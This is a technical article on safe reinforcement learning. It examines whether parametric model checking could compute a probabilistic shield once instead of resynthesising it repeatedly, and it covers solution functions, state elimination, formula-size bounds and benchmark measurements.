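# Parametric model checking as an alternative to repeated shield synthesis

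## Why are shields recomputed during learning, and what would computing one once mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that tries out actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. This can be dangerous, since an agent learning to fly a drone may fly it into a building. A shield blocks an action when its danger, calculated from a mathematical model of the environment, is too high, and leaves every other choice to the agent. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield's safety guarantee holds only relative to the model. If a probability in the model is wrong, the error carries over to the shield.

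Learning usually starts without the probabilities needed to compute a shield. As the agent collects data, its estimates of them change, and the whole shield is usually recomputed from the new estimates, many times in one training run. Parametric model checking might make this unnecessary. Model checking automatically analyzes whether a model meets a specification. The parametric kind keeps the unknown probabilities in the model as symbols, so a single analysis covers all the values they could take.

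### Models, risk and shields

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent picks an action in each state, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state (formal-methods papers also call it a "strategy" or "scheduler"). Once a policy fixes every choice, only the random transitions remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

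The running example is a small corridor. A robot in state s has to reach a goal. It can take the "short" way along a ledge or the "long" way around it. On the short way, it slips with probability p and ends up at the edge, state e. It has no choice of action there. It either slips again, also with probability p, and falls, or climbs back to s.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
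| s | short | goal | 1 − p |
| s | short | e | p |
| s | long | goal | 0.95 |
| s | long | fallen | 0.05 |
| e | (only one) | fallen | p |
| e | (only one) | s | 1 − p |

Risk is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state (here, "fallen"), or of reaching one within a stated number of steps. It depends on the policy, so a shield needs a convention about what the agent does later, and the convention is generous: after the action in question, the agent behaves as safely as it can. Write V(x) for the smallest risk that any policy achieves from state x. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and in all other states it satisfies

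$$V(x) = \min_a \sum_y P(x,a,y)\,V(y),$$

where P(x,a,y) is the probability of moving from x to y under action a. V is the smallest solution of these equations. The risk of a single action a in x is the sum on the right without the minimum, and the shield allows a in x if that sum is at most a threshold, written λ.

Suppose p is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. The safest behaviour from s is to go long, with a risk of 0.05. From e the robot falls with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to s, where it can go long, so the risk at e is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. "Short" leads to e half of the time, so its risk is about 0.263 and the shield blocks it. If p is 0.2 instead, a robot that goes short every time, however often it has to climb back, falls with a probability of about 0.048. This makes "short" the safest action in the corridor, slightly safer than "long".

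For larger models, software finds V by value iteration, which starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others and applies the equation repeatedly. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) note in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these values approach V from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, so they use refined versions of the algorithm that provide one. Könighofer and colleagues often count only the risk over the next h steps, because over an endless run even a tiny risk per step makes the probability of eventual harm one. Computing this bounded risk takes time linear in the number of states, actions and steps.

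Shield definitions differ in how they decide which actions to block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares each action with the safest one available in the same state, and blocks it if its risk exceeds the lowest by more than a chosen factor. This relative rule always leaves the agent at least one action, whereas a fixed threshold can rule out every action in a dangerous state. Users of fixed thresholds therefore add a fallback, such as allowing any action whose risk is close to the lowest.

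A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot passes through four states and can take a 0.1 chance of disaster in each. A shield with λ = 0.1 allows this every time, because the risk from that point on would stay at 0.1 if the robot took no more chances afterwards. A robot that takes the chance in all four states meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The example comes from Könighofer and colleagues, who accept this weakness to keep the rule simple. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both keep the total risk of every run within the threshold and leave every safe policy untouched. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do obtain a guarantee for whole runs, by adding a risk budget to the agent's state. Learners recompute the simpler shield, which has one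 test per state and action, in the loop described next.

### The loop of learning and resynthesis

In the usual setting the learner knows the transition graph, that is, which states can follow which under each action, but not the probabilities. One could gather plenty of data first and compute a good shield afterwards. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reject this because nothing would protect the agent while it gathers the data. They interleave the two activities instead:

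1. Start with an empty record of observed transitions.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from the record and the known graph.
3. Compute a shield for the estimated model. (Formal-methods researchers call this synthesis.)
4. Run a fixed number of episodes under that shield, updating the policy and adding every observed transition to the record.
5. Go back to step 2.

Every pass after the first is a resynthesis, in which the model checker solves the whole model from scratch although only some numbers in it have changed. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of this loop. The system updates the estimates continuously while it runs, and at regular intervals it builds a new finite model, synthesises a new shield and discards the old one.

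The corridor makes it easy to follow a few passes. Let the true p be 0.2 and λ be 0.1. One of the estimators in the work of Brorholt and colleagues adds a prior weight w to the count of each possible successor, so that a state–action pair without data starts with equal probabilities. With two successors and k slips in n trials, the estimate of p is

$$\hat p = \frac{w + k - 1}{2w + n - 2}.$$

They set w to 10. Suppose further that the robot picks a random action in 5% of its steps, as theirs does, and that the loop updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. While the shield blocks "short", only these random steps take the robot onto the ledge, which gives very roughly 30 trials per 1,000 episodes. If a fifth of the trials end in a slip, this happens:

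| Episodes completed | Trials | Slips | Estimate of p | Risk of "short" | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.263 | block |
| 1,000 | 30 | 6 | 0.313 | 0.108 | block |
| 2,000 | 60 | 12 | 0.269 | 0.082 | allow |

The shield therefore blocks the safest action for 2,000 episodes because the estimate is still too coarse. Brorholt and colleagues describe the general problem that a shield can't distinguish an action that the data have shown to be risky from one with hardly any data. This is one reason to keep updating the shield, and it is also why their agent draws its random actions from all actions, not only the allowed ones. In the corridor, a robot that explored only within the shield would never step onto the ledge, so the estimate would stay at 0.5 and recomputing the shield would change nothing.

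The trials in the table pool slips at s and e, which requires knowing that the same p governs both. The estimators of Brorholt and colleagues don't use this knowledge. They treat each state–action pair separately, so they would produce two estimates.

Updates also matter in the opposite case, when early luck makes a dangerous action look harmless. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield built on a single best guess for each probability can violate safety for this reason. Many learners therefore keep an interval for each probability instead. These intervals shrink as data come in, so the shield still has to be recomputed.

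How often to recompute the shield is a compromise. Brorholt and colleagues consider the estimate and the shield update the most computationally demanding operations in their method, and by default repeat them only every 1,000 episodes. Könighofer and colleagues also note that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge under a shield, provided the shield's interventions stay fixed over time. Replacing the shield effectively changes the agent's environment, and computing the new shield faster would not avoid this problem.

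Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues store the shield as a lookup table. Because the risks themselves are available, a user can change the threshold while the system runs, and the shield only has to repeat some comparisons. Changing p takes more computation because it alters the stored risks. To update the shield for a new p as easily, one would have to store each risk as a function of p.

### Parameters and regions

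A parameter is a symbol that stands for an unknown number in the transition probabilities, like p in the corridor. A parametric MDP, such as the corridor, is an MDP whose transition probabilities are expressions in such symbols, and a parametric Markov chain is the same thing without choices. The general definitions allow complicated expressions, but Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) observe in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* that most models in practice use only simple ones such as p and 1 − p. If the robot always goes short, the corridor becomes a parametric Markov chain. If it always goes long, no transition it can take from s onward depends on p.

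Replacing each parameter with a number gives an ordinary model. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) therefore describes a parametric chain as an uncountable family of ordinary chains, one for each admissible choice of values. Its standard example adapts Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao's 1976 method for simulating a fair six-sided die by repeatedly flipping a fair coin. The parametric version alternates between two coins with unknown biases x and y. Each face has probability 1/6 if both coins are fair, and biased coins change these probabilities in a way that depends on both x and y.

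A region is a set of parameter values, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. For the two coins, the box in which both x and y lie between 0.45 and 0.55 is the region of almost fair coins. For the corridor, a region is an interval, such as p between 0.1 and 0.3. Every transition that contains p uses the same value of p from the interval, so a region is more informative than a separate range for each transition.

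Parameter values are graph-preserving if they give every possible transition a probability above zero. In the corridor this means 0 < p < 1. At p = 0 the robot never reaches the edge, and at p = 1 it never gets back from it, so both values remove arrows from the graph. The condition matches the usual setting of shielded learning quite closely, because a learner who knows the graph, and knows that each arrow in it can occur, knows that the true parameter values are graph-preserving. The learner still does not know where in the admissible range they lie.

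### What "compute once" can mean

The proposal to compute a shield once can mean at least three things, which differ in what work remains when a new estimate arrives.

On the most ambitious reading, the result of the one computation is **a formula**. For the probability that the two-coin die shows a two, Junges and colleagues give

$$f(x,y) = \frac{x\,(1-x)\,(1-y)}{1-xy}.$$

Fair coins yield 1/6, as expected, and biases of 0.4 and 0.7 yield exactly 0.1, without analysing the chain again. A fraction of two polynomials that gives the probability for every admissible parameter value is called a solution function. *PARAM*, an early model checker for parametric Markov chains, produces this function in one comparatively demanding analysis, after which each new set of values requires only an evaluation. Users of the widely used model checker PRISM can run an ordinary analysis for each value in a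 range or, for suitable properties, use its *Parametric Model Checking* to obtain a single rational function. Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues, in *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, mention using such expressions to check systems while they run, when answers are needed quickly. Their own method instead reuses earlier results when a model has changed slightly, which reduces the work of each recomputation but still requires one.

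A shield needs more than one such function, because it needs a risk for every action in every state. Each risk assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, which may itself depend on the parameters. In the corridor, for example, "long" is the safest action at p = 0.5 and "short" at p = 0.2. Once the formulas are available, though, updating the shield only requires substituting the new estimate and comparing the results with λ. The same formulas still apply if λ changes.

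A more modest option is to precompute **a table of regions**. This means dividing the parameter space into boxes and proving for each box that the specification either holds everywhere in it or fails everywhere in it. Junges and colleagues ask where the die shows a two with probability at least 3/20, and present a division into rectangles that settles the question for 95% of the parameter space. The undecided part lies along the curve where the probability is exactly 3/20, and smaller rectangles can shrink this part but never eliminate it. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, offers this partitioning as one of its modes for parametric models.

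As a shield, such a table might contain the entry "p between 0.25 and 0.29: allow short". The estimate after 2,000 episodes, 0.269, falls in this range, so updating the shield only means looking up the entry. Because the table stores decisions rather than risks, it can't be used with a new threshold. It also needs a rule for estimates in the ranges left undecided. With λ = 0.1, the decision on "short" changes just below p = 0.3, and an estimate close to that point could force the learner either to block the action as a precaution or to solve the model after all.

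The phrase can also refer to **a prepared model**. Building a model from its description takes work that need not be repeated if the graph stays the same. An example in the documentation of stormpy, the Python interface to Storm, builds the parametric die once and sets both parameters to 0.4. A component called an instantiator then produces the ordinary chain with these numbers, which is passed to the model checker. The instantiator evaluates the expressions on the transitions and returns a model, not a risk.

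Replacing the numbers in a prepared model is convenient for a learner and may save a good deal of time where building the model is slow. But the equations for V must still be solved after every change of the estimate, whether the model is the corridor or has a million states. This method is therefore still resynthesis, only without rebuilding the model, while the formula and the table move the solving to before learning begins.

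## How does a risk become a formula, and how large does the formula get?

Once a policy has fixed every choice, the risk is always a fraction of two polynomials in the parameters. With no actions left to compare, the equations for the risk lose their minimum and become linear, and solving linear equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If some coefficients are symbols, the same four operations produce a fraction with symbols in it. If r(x) is the risk from state x, the equations for a robot in the corridor that always goes short are

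$$r(s) = p\,r(e), \qquad r(e) = p + (1-p)\,r(s).$$

Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but a model of a real system may have a hundred thousand. Whether computing a shield once is feasible depends largely on the length of the resulting fractions and the time software takes to find them.

### Removing states one at a time

Software often solves such equations by state elimination on the chain's graph. As Dehnert, Junges and colleagues recount in *PROPhESY*, Conrado Daws showed in 2004 that this yields the solution function. The method resembles a textbook procedure for turning a finite automaton into a regular expression. Hahn and colleagues implemented it in PARAM, and PRISM, Storm and PROPhESY (a tool for parametric chains) later adopted it.

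To eliminate a state x, the software gives every predecessor u of x a direct transition to every successor v of x. It adds the probability of the detour through x to whatever probability the pair already had:

$$P(u,v) \leftarrow P(u,v) + \frac{P(u,x)\,P(x,v)}{1-P(x,x)}.$$

The denominator accounts for a self-loop, a transition from x back to x. If the chain stays in x with probability ℓ at each step, it can take the loop any number of times before it leaves, and summing over these possibilities gives 1 + ℓ + ℓ² + … = 1/(1 − ℓ). After this update no transition leads to x, so the software can remove it. The risk from every remaining state is unchanged.

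In the corridor under "always short", this takes two steps:

1. Eliminate e. Its only predecessor is s. The detour from s through e to "fallen" becomes a direct transition with probability p · p = p². The detour from s through e back to s becomes a self-loop on s with probability p(1 − p).
2. Remove the self-loop. State s now leads to the goal with probability 1 − p, to "fallen" with probability p² and to itself with probability p(1 − p). Dividing the first two by 1 − p(1 − p) accounts for all the rounds the robot may make.

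The transition from s to "fallen" now carries the solution function

$$f(p) = \frac{p^2}{1-p+p^2}.$$

It gives 0.011 at p = 0.1 and 0.114 at p = 0.3.

Plain state elimination saves work by keeping only the starting state's function, but that is not enough for a shield. Junges and colleagues describe a variant that produces a function for every state. In the corridor, this variant would also return p/(1 − p + p²) for the edge.

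If the shield only counts falls within the next h steps, the formula has no denominator, because there is no endless series to sum up. It isn't necessarily shorter. The robot can fall at step 2, 4, 6 and so on, so its risk within 100 steps is

$$p^2 \sum_{i=0}^{49} \bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^i,$$

which is a polynomial of degree 100, while the risk over an endless run fits on one line. Junges and colleagues recommend computing such bounded formulas by repeated multiplication with the symbolic transition matrix, once per step, rather than by state elimination.

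### Where the size comes from

Each new label in the update rule contains up to four old ones. If the software never simplifies the expressions, ten eliminations can put 4¹⁰, or about a million, copies of the original labels into a single expression. Naive elimination leads to exponentially large polynomials, an observation that Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, credit to Hahn and colleagues. PARAM therefore cancels common factors of the numerator and denominator after every step.

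An example chain from Junges and colleagues shows where common factors come from. From s₀ the system moves to s₁ with probability p and to s₂ otherwise. From s₁ it moves to s₂ with probability q and otherwise reaches the target. From s₂ it moves to s₁ with probability q and otherwise ends in a dead end. Eliminating s₂ gives s₁ a self-loop with probability q², so the probability of the transition from s₁ to the target becomes (1 − q)/(1 − q²). The numerator and denominator share the factor 1 − q, and cancelling it leaves 1/(1 + q). The probability of reaching the target from s₀ is then (p + q − pq)/(1 + q). Without the cancellation, the factor would stay in the formula and multiply with others in every later step. Finding it requires computing the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which is slow when they contain several parameters.

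Some formulas grow even though there is nothing to cancel. Suppose the robot has to cross n gaps in a row. At gap i it jumps and lands safely with probability pᵢ. If it misses, it grabs a rope, which holds with probability qᵢ. The probability of getting past this gap is pᵢ + qᵢ − pᵢqᵢ, and the probability of getting past all of them is the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (p_i + q_i - p_i q_i).$$

Multiplying out the brackets means choosing one of three terms from each, and every combination of choices gives a different product of parameters, so the expanded form has 3ⁿ terms for n gaps. With ten gaps, the chain has 22 states and the expanded form has 59,049 terms, while the factored form has 30. With twenty gaps, the expanded form has about 3.5 billion terms and the factored form has 60.

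The formula grows this large only when every gap has its own parameters. If all ten gaps share one p and one q, many of the terms combine, and expanding (p + q − pq)¹⁰ leaves just 66.

### What is proved about the size

Baier, Hensel and colleagues, in *Parametric Markov Chains*, a later and extended version of the 2017 work, give bounds in both directions. Suppose there are n equations and k parameters, and each transition probability is a linear expression such as p or 1 − p. Then numerator and denominator have degree at most n, and simple counting shows that each has at most

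$$\binom{n+k}{k}$$

terms. For 20 equations this is 231 with two parameters and about 138 billion with twenty.

Baier and colleagues show that such growth can occur, which an upper bound alone does not prove. They construct a family of chains with k parameters and k + 3 states. The initial state s₀ moves to each of the other states with equal probability. State sᵢ moves to the goal with probability xᵢ and divides the remaining probability equally among the later states sᵢ₊₁, …, sₖ and a failure state. Although the chain has no loops, the probability of reaching the goal is a polynomial whose expanded form has one term for every subset of the parameters, or 2ᵏ terms in total. With 30 parameters and 33 states, that is more than a billion terms. The result also refutes an earlier claim by Lanotte and colleagues that software can compute the expanded functions in polynomial time for any number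 of parameters.

The claim is true for a fixed number of parameters. Baier and colleagues prove that the running time is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and the degree of the transition probabilities, raised to the power k, where k is the number of parameters. With one or two parameters, this means the running time can't grow exponentially with the size of the model, but the bound is too large to be useful with forty.

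The size of the formula therefore depends heavily on how the learner models its uncertainty. A single slip probability for the whole environment gives k = 1, however many states there are. The separate estimates of Brorholt and colleagues amount to at least one parameter per uncertain state–action pair, so k grows with the model. In the corridor, the formula stays short even with separate slip probabilities pₛ at the start and pₑ at the edge, and the risk is pₛpₑ/(1 − pₛ + pₛpₑ). In a grid with a thousand uncertain cells, the expanded formula may be too large to compute.

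Answering questions about the risk can be hard even without writing the function out, as Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) show in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*. They ask whether any parameter values make the probability of reaching a target satisfy a bound such as "at least one half". For chains, this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a root, even for very simple chains. The problem remains this hard when only graph-preserving values are allowed. If the number of parameters is fixed, however, the question for chains can be answered in polynomial time.

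This hardness concerns a search through all parameter values, so it matters for certifying a shield over a whole range of values. A learner that already has an estimate needs the risk only at that point, and for an ordinary Markov chain, software can compute it in polynomial time without a formula. The bounds on the number of terms matter directly when a formula is stored.

### Measured sizes

We can learn little about typical models from worst-case proofs, so the measurements of Junges and colleagues are useful. In the 2024 journal edition of their article, they computed solution functions in nine ways: state elimination in seven different orders, a method that eliminates whole sets of transitions at once, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations. They ran each with and without first merging equivalent states, for a total of 18 configurations. Each run was limited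 to one hour and 16 GB of memory.

Three of the models behave quite differently. NAND multiplexing builds a reliable logic device from unreliable gates by duplicating them. Its two parameters are error probabilities, and N and K set the amount of redundancy. Herman's protocol lets a ring of N processes recover from a state with too many tokens. Each process passes on a token with probability p. The function gives the expected recovery time instead of a probability, but elimination works almost the same way. The network model describes a scheduler whose random choices are the parameters.

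| Model | Parameters | States (after merging) | Terms, numerator / denominator | Configurations that finished | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, N = 7 | 1 | 129 (16) | 29 / 30 | 11 of 18 | 0.37 s |
| Herman, N = 9 | 1 | 513 (347) | 151 / 152 | 8 of 18 | 114 s |
| NAND, K = 5, N = 10 | 2 | 35,112 (23,603) | 1,220 / 1 | 15 of 18 | 3.3 s |
| NAND, K = 5, N = 20 | 2 | 384,772 (288,102) | 4,640 / 1 | 13 of 18 | 88 s |
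| NAND, K = 5, N = 30 | 2 | 1,697,732 (1,345,507) | 10,260 / 1 | 1 of 18 | 3,031 s |
| Network, largest | 52 | 392 (392) | 1,377 / 1 | 16 of 18 | 0.12 s |

The largest NAND function has degree 330 and 10,260 terms, while the chain has 1.7 million states. Evaluating the function should take far less work than solving the chain again. Finding the formula was slower. It took about 50 minutes, and 17 of the 18 configurations failed.

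Herman's protocol is the more worrying case, because it has a single parameter and only a few hundred states. For nine processes, the numerator has degree 150 and the denominator degree 152, so the result is a fraction with only about 300 terms. More than half of the configurations still failed to compute it within an hour. Baier and colleagues, who used a different machine and a 30-minute limit, report that none of their solvers could handle eleven processes, although merging left only 181 equations. Evidently, the computation can take a long time even though its running time has a polynomial bound.

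The network model, however, has 52 parameters and is still easy to handle. The structure of the graph determines how close the formula comes to the worst-case size set by the number of parameters.

For a shield, these figures are probably too optimistic, because each function in the table describes the value from one initial state. If every state of the merged NAND chain with N = 30 needed its own function, and the average function had a tenth as many terms as the one in the table, the functions would contain more than a billion terms in total. Baier and colleagues measure how long it takes to compute the functions for all states at once, which is closer to what a shield requires.

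### Why evaluation needs exact arithmetic

Junges and colleagues advise always using exact arithmetic to substitute an estimate into a finished formula, because ordinary computer arithmetic is numerically unstable on such formulas.

The difficulty is cancellation between huge numbers. Suppose a falling robot has 60 chances to grab a rope, each of which succeeds with probability p. It falls to the ground with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 10⁻⁶⁰ at p = 0.9. In expanded form this becomes a sum of 61 terms with alternating signs,

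$$1 - 60p + 1770p^2 - 34220p^3 + \dots + p^{60},$$

and at p = 0.9 the largest of them exceed 5 × 10¹⁵. Standard floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so they represent numbers of this size only to the nearest integer. The terms should cancel almost perfectly, but the rounding errors remain, and the calculated "probability" can be negative or greater than one. A shield that compares it with a threshold of 0.1 would be deciding on noise.

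Exact arithmetic avoids this by storing every number as a fraction of two integers of any length. This suits a learner because estimates computed from counts are already fractions. The corridor estimate after 2,000 episodes, for example, is exactly 7/26. But the integers become long. In a polynomial of degree 330, the highest power of 7/26 has a denominator with 467 digits. Arithmetic on such long integers is tolerable for one formula with ten thousand terms, but with a separate formula for each of a million states, it would take up much of the time that the formulas were meant to save.

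### What the remedies achieve

**The order of elimination** is the easiest thing to change. Eliminating a state with 100 predecessors and 100 successors can create 10,000 new transitions, so it is usually better to start with states that have few neighbours or whose transitions carry short expressions. The order can greatly affect running time. On Herman's protocol with seven processes, most of Junges and colleagues' successful configurations finished within a second, while seven others timed out after an hour. Baier and colleagues solved one NAND instance in 0.19 seconds with their best order and in 79 seconds with their worst.

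No efficient way to find the best order is known. For the related problem on automata, finding an order that gives the shortest result is NP-hard even without loops. Junges and colleagues therefore use rules of thumb. The only one that solved all 18 of their test instances updates its choice after each step, based on the degree and number of terms of the remaining expressions. A better order shortens the computation, but it can't reduce the number of terms in the final function, because every order gives the same fraction once all common factors are removed.

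**Merging equivalent states** reduces the chain before elimination starts. Two states are equivalent if both are safe or both are unsafe, and they move to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. They then have the same risk, so a shield can treat them as one state without losing accuracy. Baier and colleagues used merging to reduce 25,103 equations to 40 in an instance of the Crowds protocol, which hides the sender of a message by routing it through random users. The fastest solver's time fell from 118 seconds to 0.06. In the largest NAND instance, however, merging removed only about a fifth of the states. Merging can also be slow. Junges and colleagues needed 3,305 seconds to merge the roughly 40,000 states of a file-transfer protocol.

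The probabilities also have to be equal as expressions, for all parameter values. Two ledges with the same slip probability p may be equivalent, but they stop being equivalent once a learner gives each its own parameter. Merging therefore tends to fail in models with many parameters, where it is most needed.

**Factored storage** keeps a polynomial as a product for as long as possible. Storm does this and also keeps a record of factors it has already compared, which makes common divisors easier to find. Factored storage is ideal for the robot with ten gaps because it preserves the product's 30 terms. But every elimination step also includes an addition, and a sum of two products usually has to be expanded unless they share a factor.

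Factored storage saves no space for the family of chains with 2ᵏ terms. The probability is a polynomial of the form A + Bx₁, where A and B contain only the other parameters, and a short calculation gives A + (k + 1)B = 1. If the polynomial were a product of two non-constant factors, one of them would not contain x₁. That factor would have to divide both A and B, and therefore also 1, so it would be a constant after all. The polynomial therefore cannot be factored, and its factored form is the same as its expanded form.

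**Fraction-free elimination** attacks the cost of finding common divisors. It is a version of Gaussian elimination that goes back at least to the nineteenth-century mathematician Camille Jordan. Write the equations as a matrix with entries aᵢⱼ. Ordinary elimination divides by an entry and thereby creates fractions. One can avoid them by cross-multiplying, but then the degree of the entries doubles in each step. The fraction-free version cross-multiplies and then divides by the diagonal entry from the previous step:

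$$a_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{a_{mm}\,a_{ij} - a_{im}\,a_{mj}}{a_{m-1,m-1}}.$$

This division leaves no remainder, by a theorem about determinants, so the software can divide out a common factor without having to search for it. With linear entries, the degree after ten steps is at most 11 instead of 1,024.

In the corridor, a single step turns the two equations into (1 − p + p²) r(e) = p without introducing fractions. Substituting back gives r(s) = p² / (1 − p + p²).

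Baier and colleagues tested fraction-free elimination on chains in which every state can move to every other and each transition has its own parameter. With five ordinary states and 30 parameters, it took 0.12 seconds, while Storm's existing solvers took about 40 seconds, over 99% of it computing common divisors. With six states and 42 parameters, fraction-free elimination was the only method that finished, in about 19 seconds. With seven states and 56 parameters, no method finished within half an hour.

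The gains from fraction-free elimination depend on the graph. In chains without loops and with polynomial transition probabilities, such as NAND multiplexing, no denominator contains parameters, so computing common divisors takes little time and there is little time to save. On a Crowds instance with 2,928 equations and no merging, fraction-free elimination took 342 seconds, while Storm's solvers took about 5. Its results may also contain common factors that a user has to remove afterwards. In one test, removing them took 667 seconds, after an elimination that took 176. A shield could skip this step, because a common factor doesn't change the value and the denominator isn't zero at admissible parameter values.

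**Fragmentation** divides the model instead of improving the algebra. Fang, Calinescu and colleagues analyse each fragment separately and combine the results. Each of the ten gaps in the robot example is a natural fragment with the formula zᵢ = pᵢ + qᵢ − pᵢqᵢ, and the formula for the whole chain is the product z₁z₂…z₁₀. This gives a short list of formulas to evaluate one after another. Baier and colleagues use a related idea within fraction-free elimination. They treat each group of states that can all reach one another separately, which keeps the degrees lower.

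Cutting a chain into fragments works best if each fragment has few entrances and exits. A fragment with 50 of each may need 2,500 formulas, one for each pair of entrance and exit. The chain with seven mutually connected states has no place to cut, and the model of a robot that can roam freely across a grid may be closer to that chain than to the row of gaps.

**Shared subexpressions** avoid expansion altogether. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe store solution functions as graphs in which each node is one arithmetic operation and any number of later operations can use its result. The family of chains with 2ᵏ terms shows how much this can save. Let Tᵢ be the sum of the probabilities of reaching the goal from sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, …, sₖ, with Tₖ₊₁ = 0. Then

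$$T_i = x_i + T_{i+1}\left(1 + \frac{1-x_i}{k-i+1}\right),$$

and the probability from the initial state is (1 + T₁)/(k + 2). Each parameter requires five operations, so 30 parameters need about 150 operations instead of a billion terms.

Every parametric chain has such a graph, which can be built by recording the operations of Gaussian elimination. The number of operations grows at most with the cube of the number of states. The graph can also make exact arithmetic unnecessary. If the recorded steps replace each 1 − P(x,x) with the sum of the probabilities of moving from x to other states, then they only add, multiply and divide positive numbers, apart from initial expressions such as 1 − p. This avoids the severe cancellation between huge terms.

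This removes the problem of size, but evaluating the graph means repeating every recorded operation with numbers in place of symbols. That is the same arithmetic as eliminating the states of the ordinary chain from scratch, except that the software can calculate the parts without parameters in advance. For the chain with seven states and 56 parameters, whose expanded formula no solver found in half an hour, the graph needs only a few hundred operations, but solving the ordinary chain again for each new estimate also takes a few hundred.

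## What does a shield look like as a function of the parameters?

The formulas of the previous section each belong to one policy, but the safest policy can change with the parameters. Junges and colleagues define solution functions for a parametric MDP only relative to a policy, so a model has one for each policy. In the corridor, only s offers a choice. This leaves two deterministic policies (policies that always pick the same action in the same state) and two functions for the risk from s:

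$$f_{\text{short}}(p) = \frac{p^2}{1-p+p^2}, \qquad f_{\text{long}}(p) = 0.05.$$

For any known p, some deterministic policy is the safest from all states at once, so the lowest risk is the minimum over these functions:

$$V(s) = \min\bigl(f_{\text{short}}(p),\, f_{\text{long}}(p)\bigr).$$

The two curves cross where 19p² + p − 1 = 0, at p ≈ 0.205. The lowest risk follows the first curve up to that point and then stays at 0.05, and each piece is the solution function of a different policy. No single solution function can describe both pieces, because a fraction of two polynomials that equals 0.05 on a whole interval equals 0.05 everywhere.

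### The parametric shield

Let u stand for one choice of values for all the parameters, and let V_u(y) be the lowest risk from state y at those values. A parametric shield is a map from a state x, an action a and a choice of values u to "allow" or "block":

$$\text{Shield}(x,a,u) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } \sum_y P_u(x,a,y)\,V_u(y) \le \lambda, \\ \text{block} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

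For a fixed parameter value u, the function is an ordinary shield. For a fixed state and action, it divides the parameter space into values where the shield allows the action and values where it blocks it.

In the corridor, "short" leads to the edge with probability p, and the risk at the edge is p + (1 − p)V(s), so the risk of "short" is p[p + (1 − p)V(s)]. Below p ≈ 0.205, V(s) is the risk of always going short, and the risk of "short" is also p²/(1 − p + p²). Above that point, V(s) is 0.05 and the risk of "short" is 0.05p + 0.95p². This exceeds the threshold λ = 0.1 when p is above about 0.299, the positive root of 19p² + p − 2 = 0.

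| Range of p | Safest action in s | Risk of "short" | Shield's decision on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.205 | short | p²/(1 − p + p²) | allow |
| 0.205 to 0.299 | long | 0.05p + 0.95p² | allow |
| above 0.299 | long | 0.05p + 0.95p² | block |

"Long" has a risk of 0.05 for every p, so the shield always allows it.

The safest policy changes at 0.205 and the shield at 0.299. The policy changes where two actions have the same risk, while the shield changes where one action's risk equals λ. The two points coincide only if both actions have risk λ at the same point, which in the corridor requires λ = 0.05.

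Above p ≈ 0.205, the formula for "always short" overstates the risk of the action "short", because a robot that has climbed back from the edge can go long the next time. At p = 0.29, always going short has a risk of 0.106, compared with 0.094 for going short once and long afterwards. A shield that used the "always short" formula to assess "short" would start blocking it at p ≈ 0.282.

The edge has its own change point at p ≈ 0.092. Above this value, the edge's only action has a risk greater than 0.1, so a shield with this fixed threshold has to use its fallback at the edge for most values of p.

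The corridor's shield changes again under the relative rule, which compares each action with the safest one in the same state. Suppose the shield blocks every action with more than twice the lowest risk. It still blocks "short" for p above 0.299, where the risk of "short" exceeds twice the 0.05 risk of "long". It now also blocks "long" for p below about 0.148, where "short" is less than half as risky.

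### The number of policies

A deterministic policy picks one action in every state, so the number of policies is the product of the action counts over all states. A 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves in each cell has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or more than 10⁶⁰. Junges and colleagues remark that computing a solution function for every policy is possible but has little practical relevance.

Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova (2017), in *SEA-PARAM*, do enumerate all deterministic policies, and accept that this may only work for small examples. They see the enumeration as preprocessing. One of their models is a labyrinth of four cells. The robot starts in the south-west cell and wants to reach the north-east cell, and the north-west cell is a hole. It can head north or east from the start, and north or west from the south-east cell. In one variant, a move succeeds with probability 1 − t and otherwise takes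 the robot to the neighbouring cell at its side. (Their model has separate probabilities for slipping left and right, and t is their sum.) The risk of ending up in the hole is then:

| Move from the start | Move from the south-east cell | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| east | north | t/(1 − t + t²) |
| east | west | 1/(2 − t) |
| north | north | 1/(1 + t) |
| north | west | (1 − t)/(1 − t + t²) |

The policy in the first row is safest when t is below 0.5, and the policy in the last row is safest when t is above 0.5. A robot that slips more often than it succeeds is safest steering towards the hole, because it will probably slip past it.

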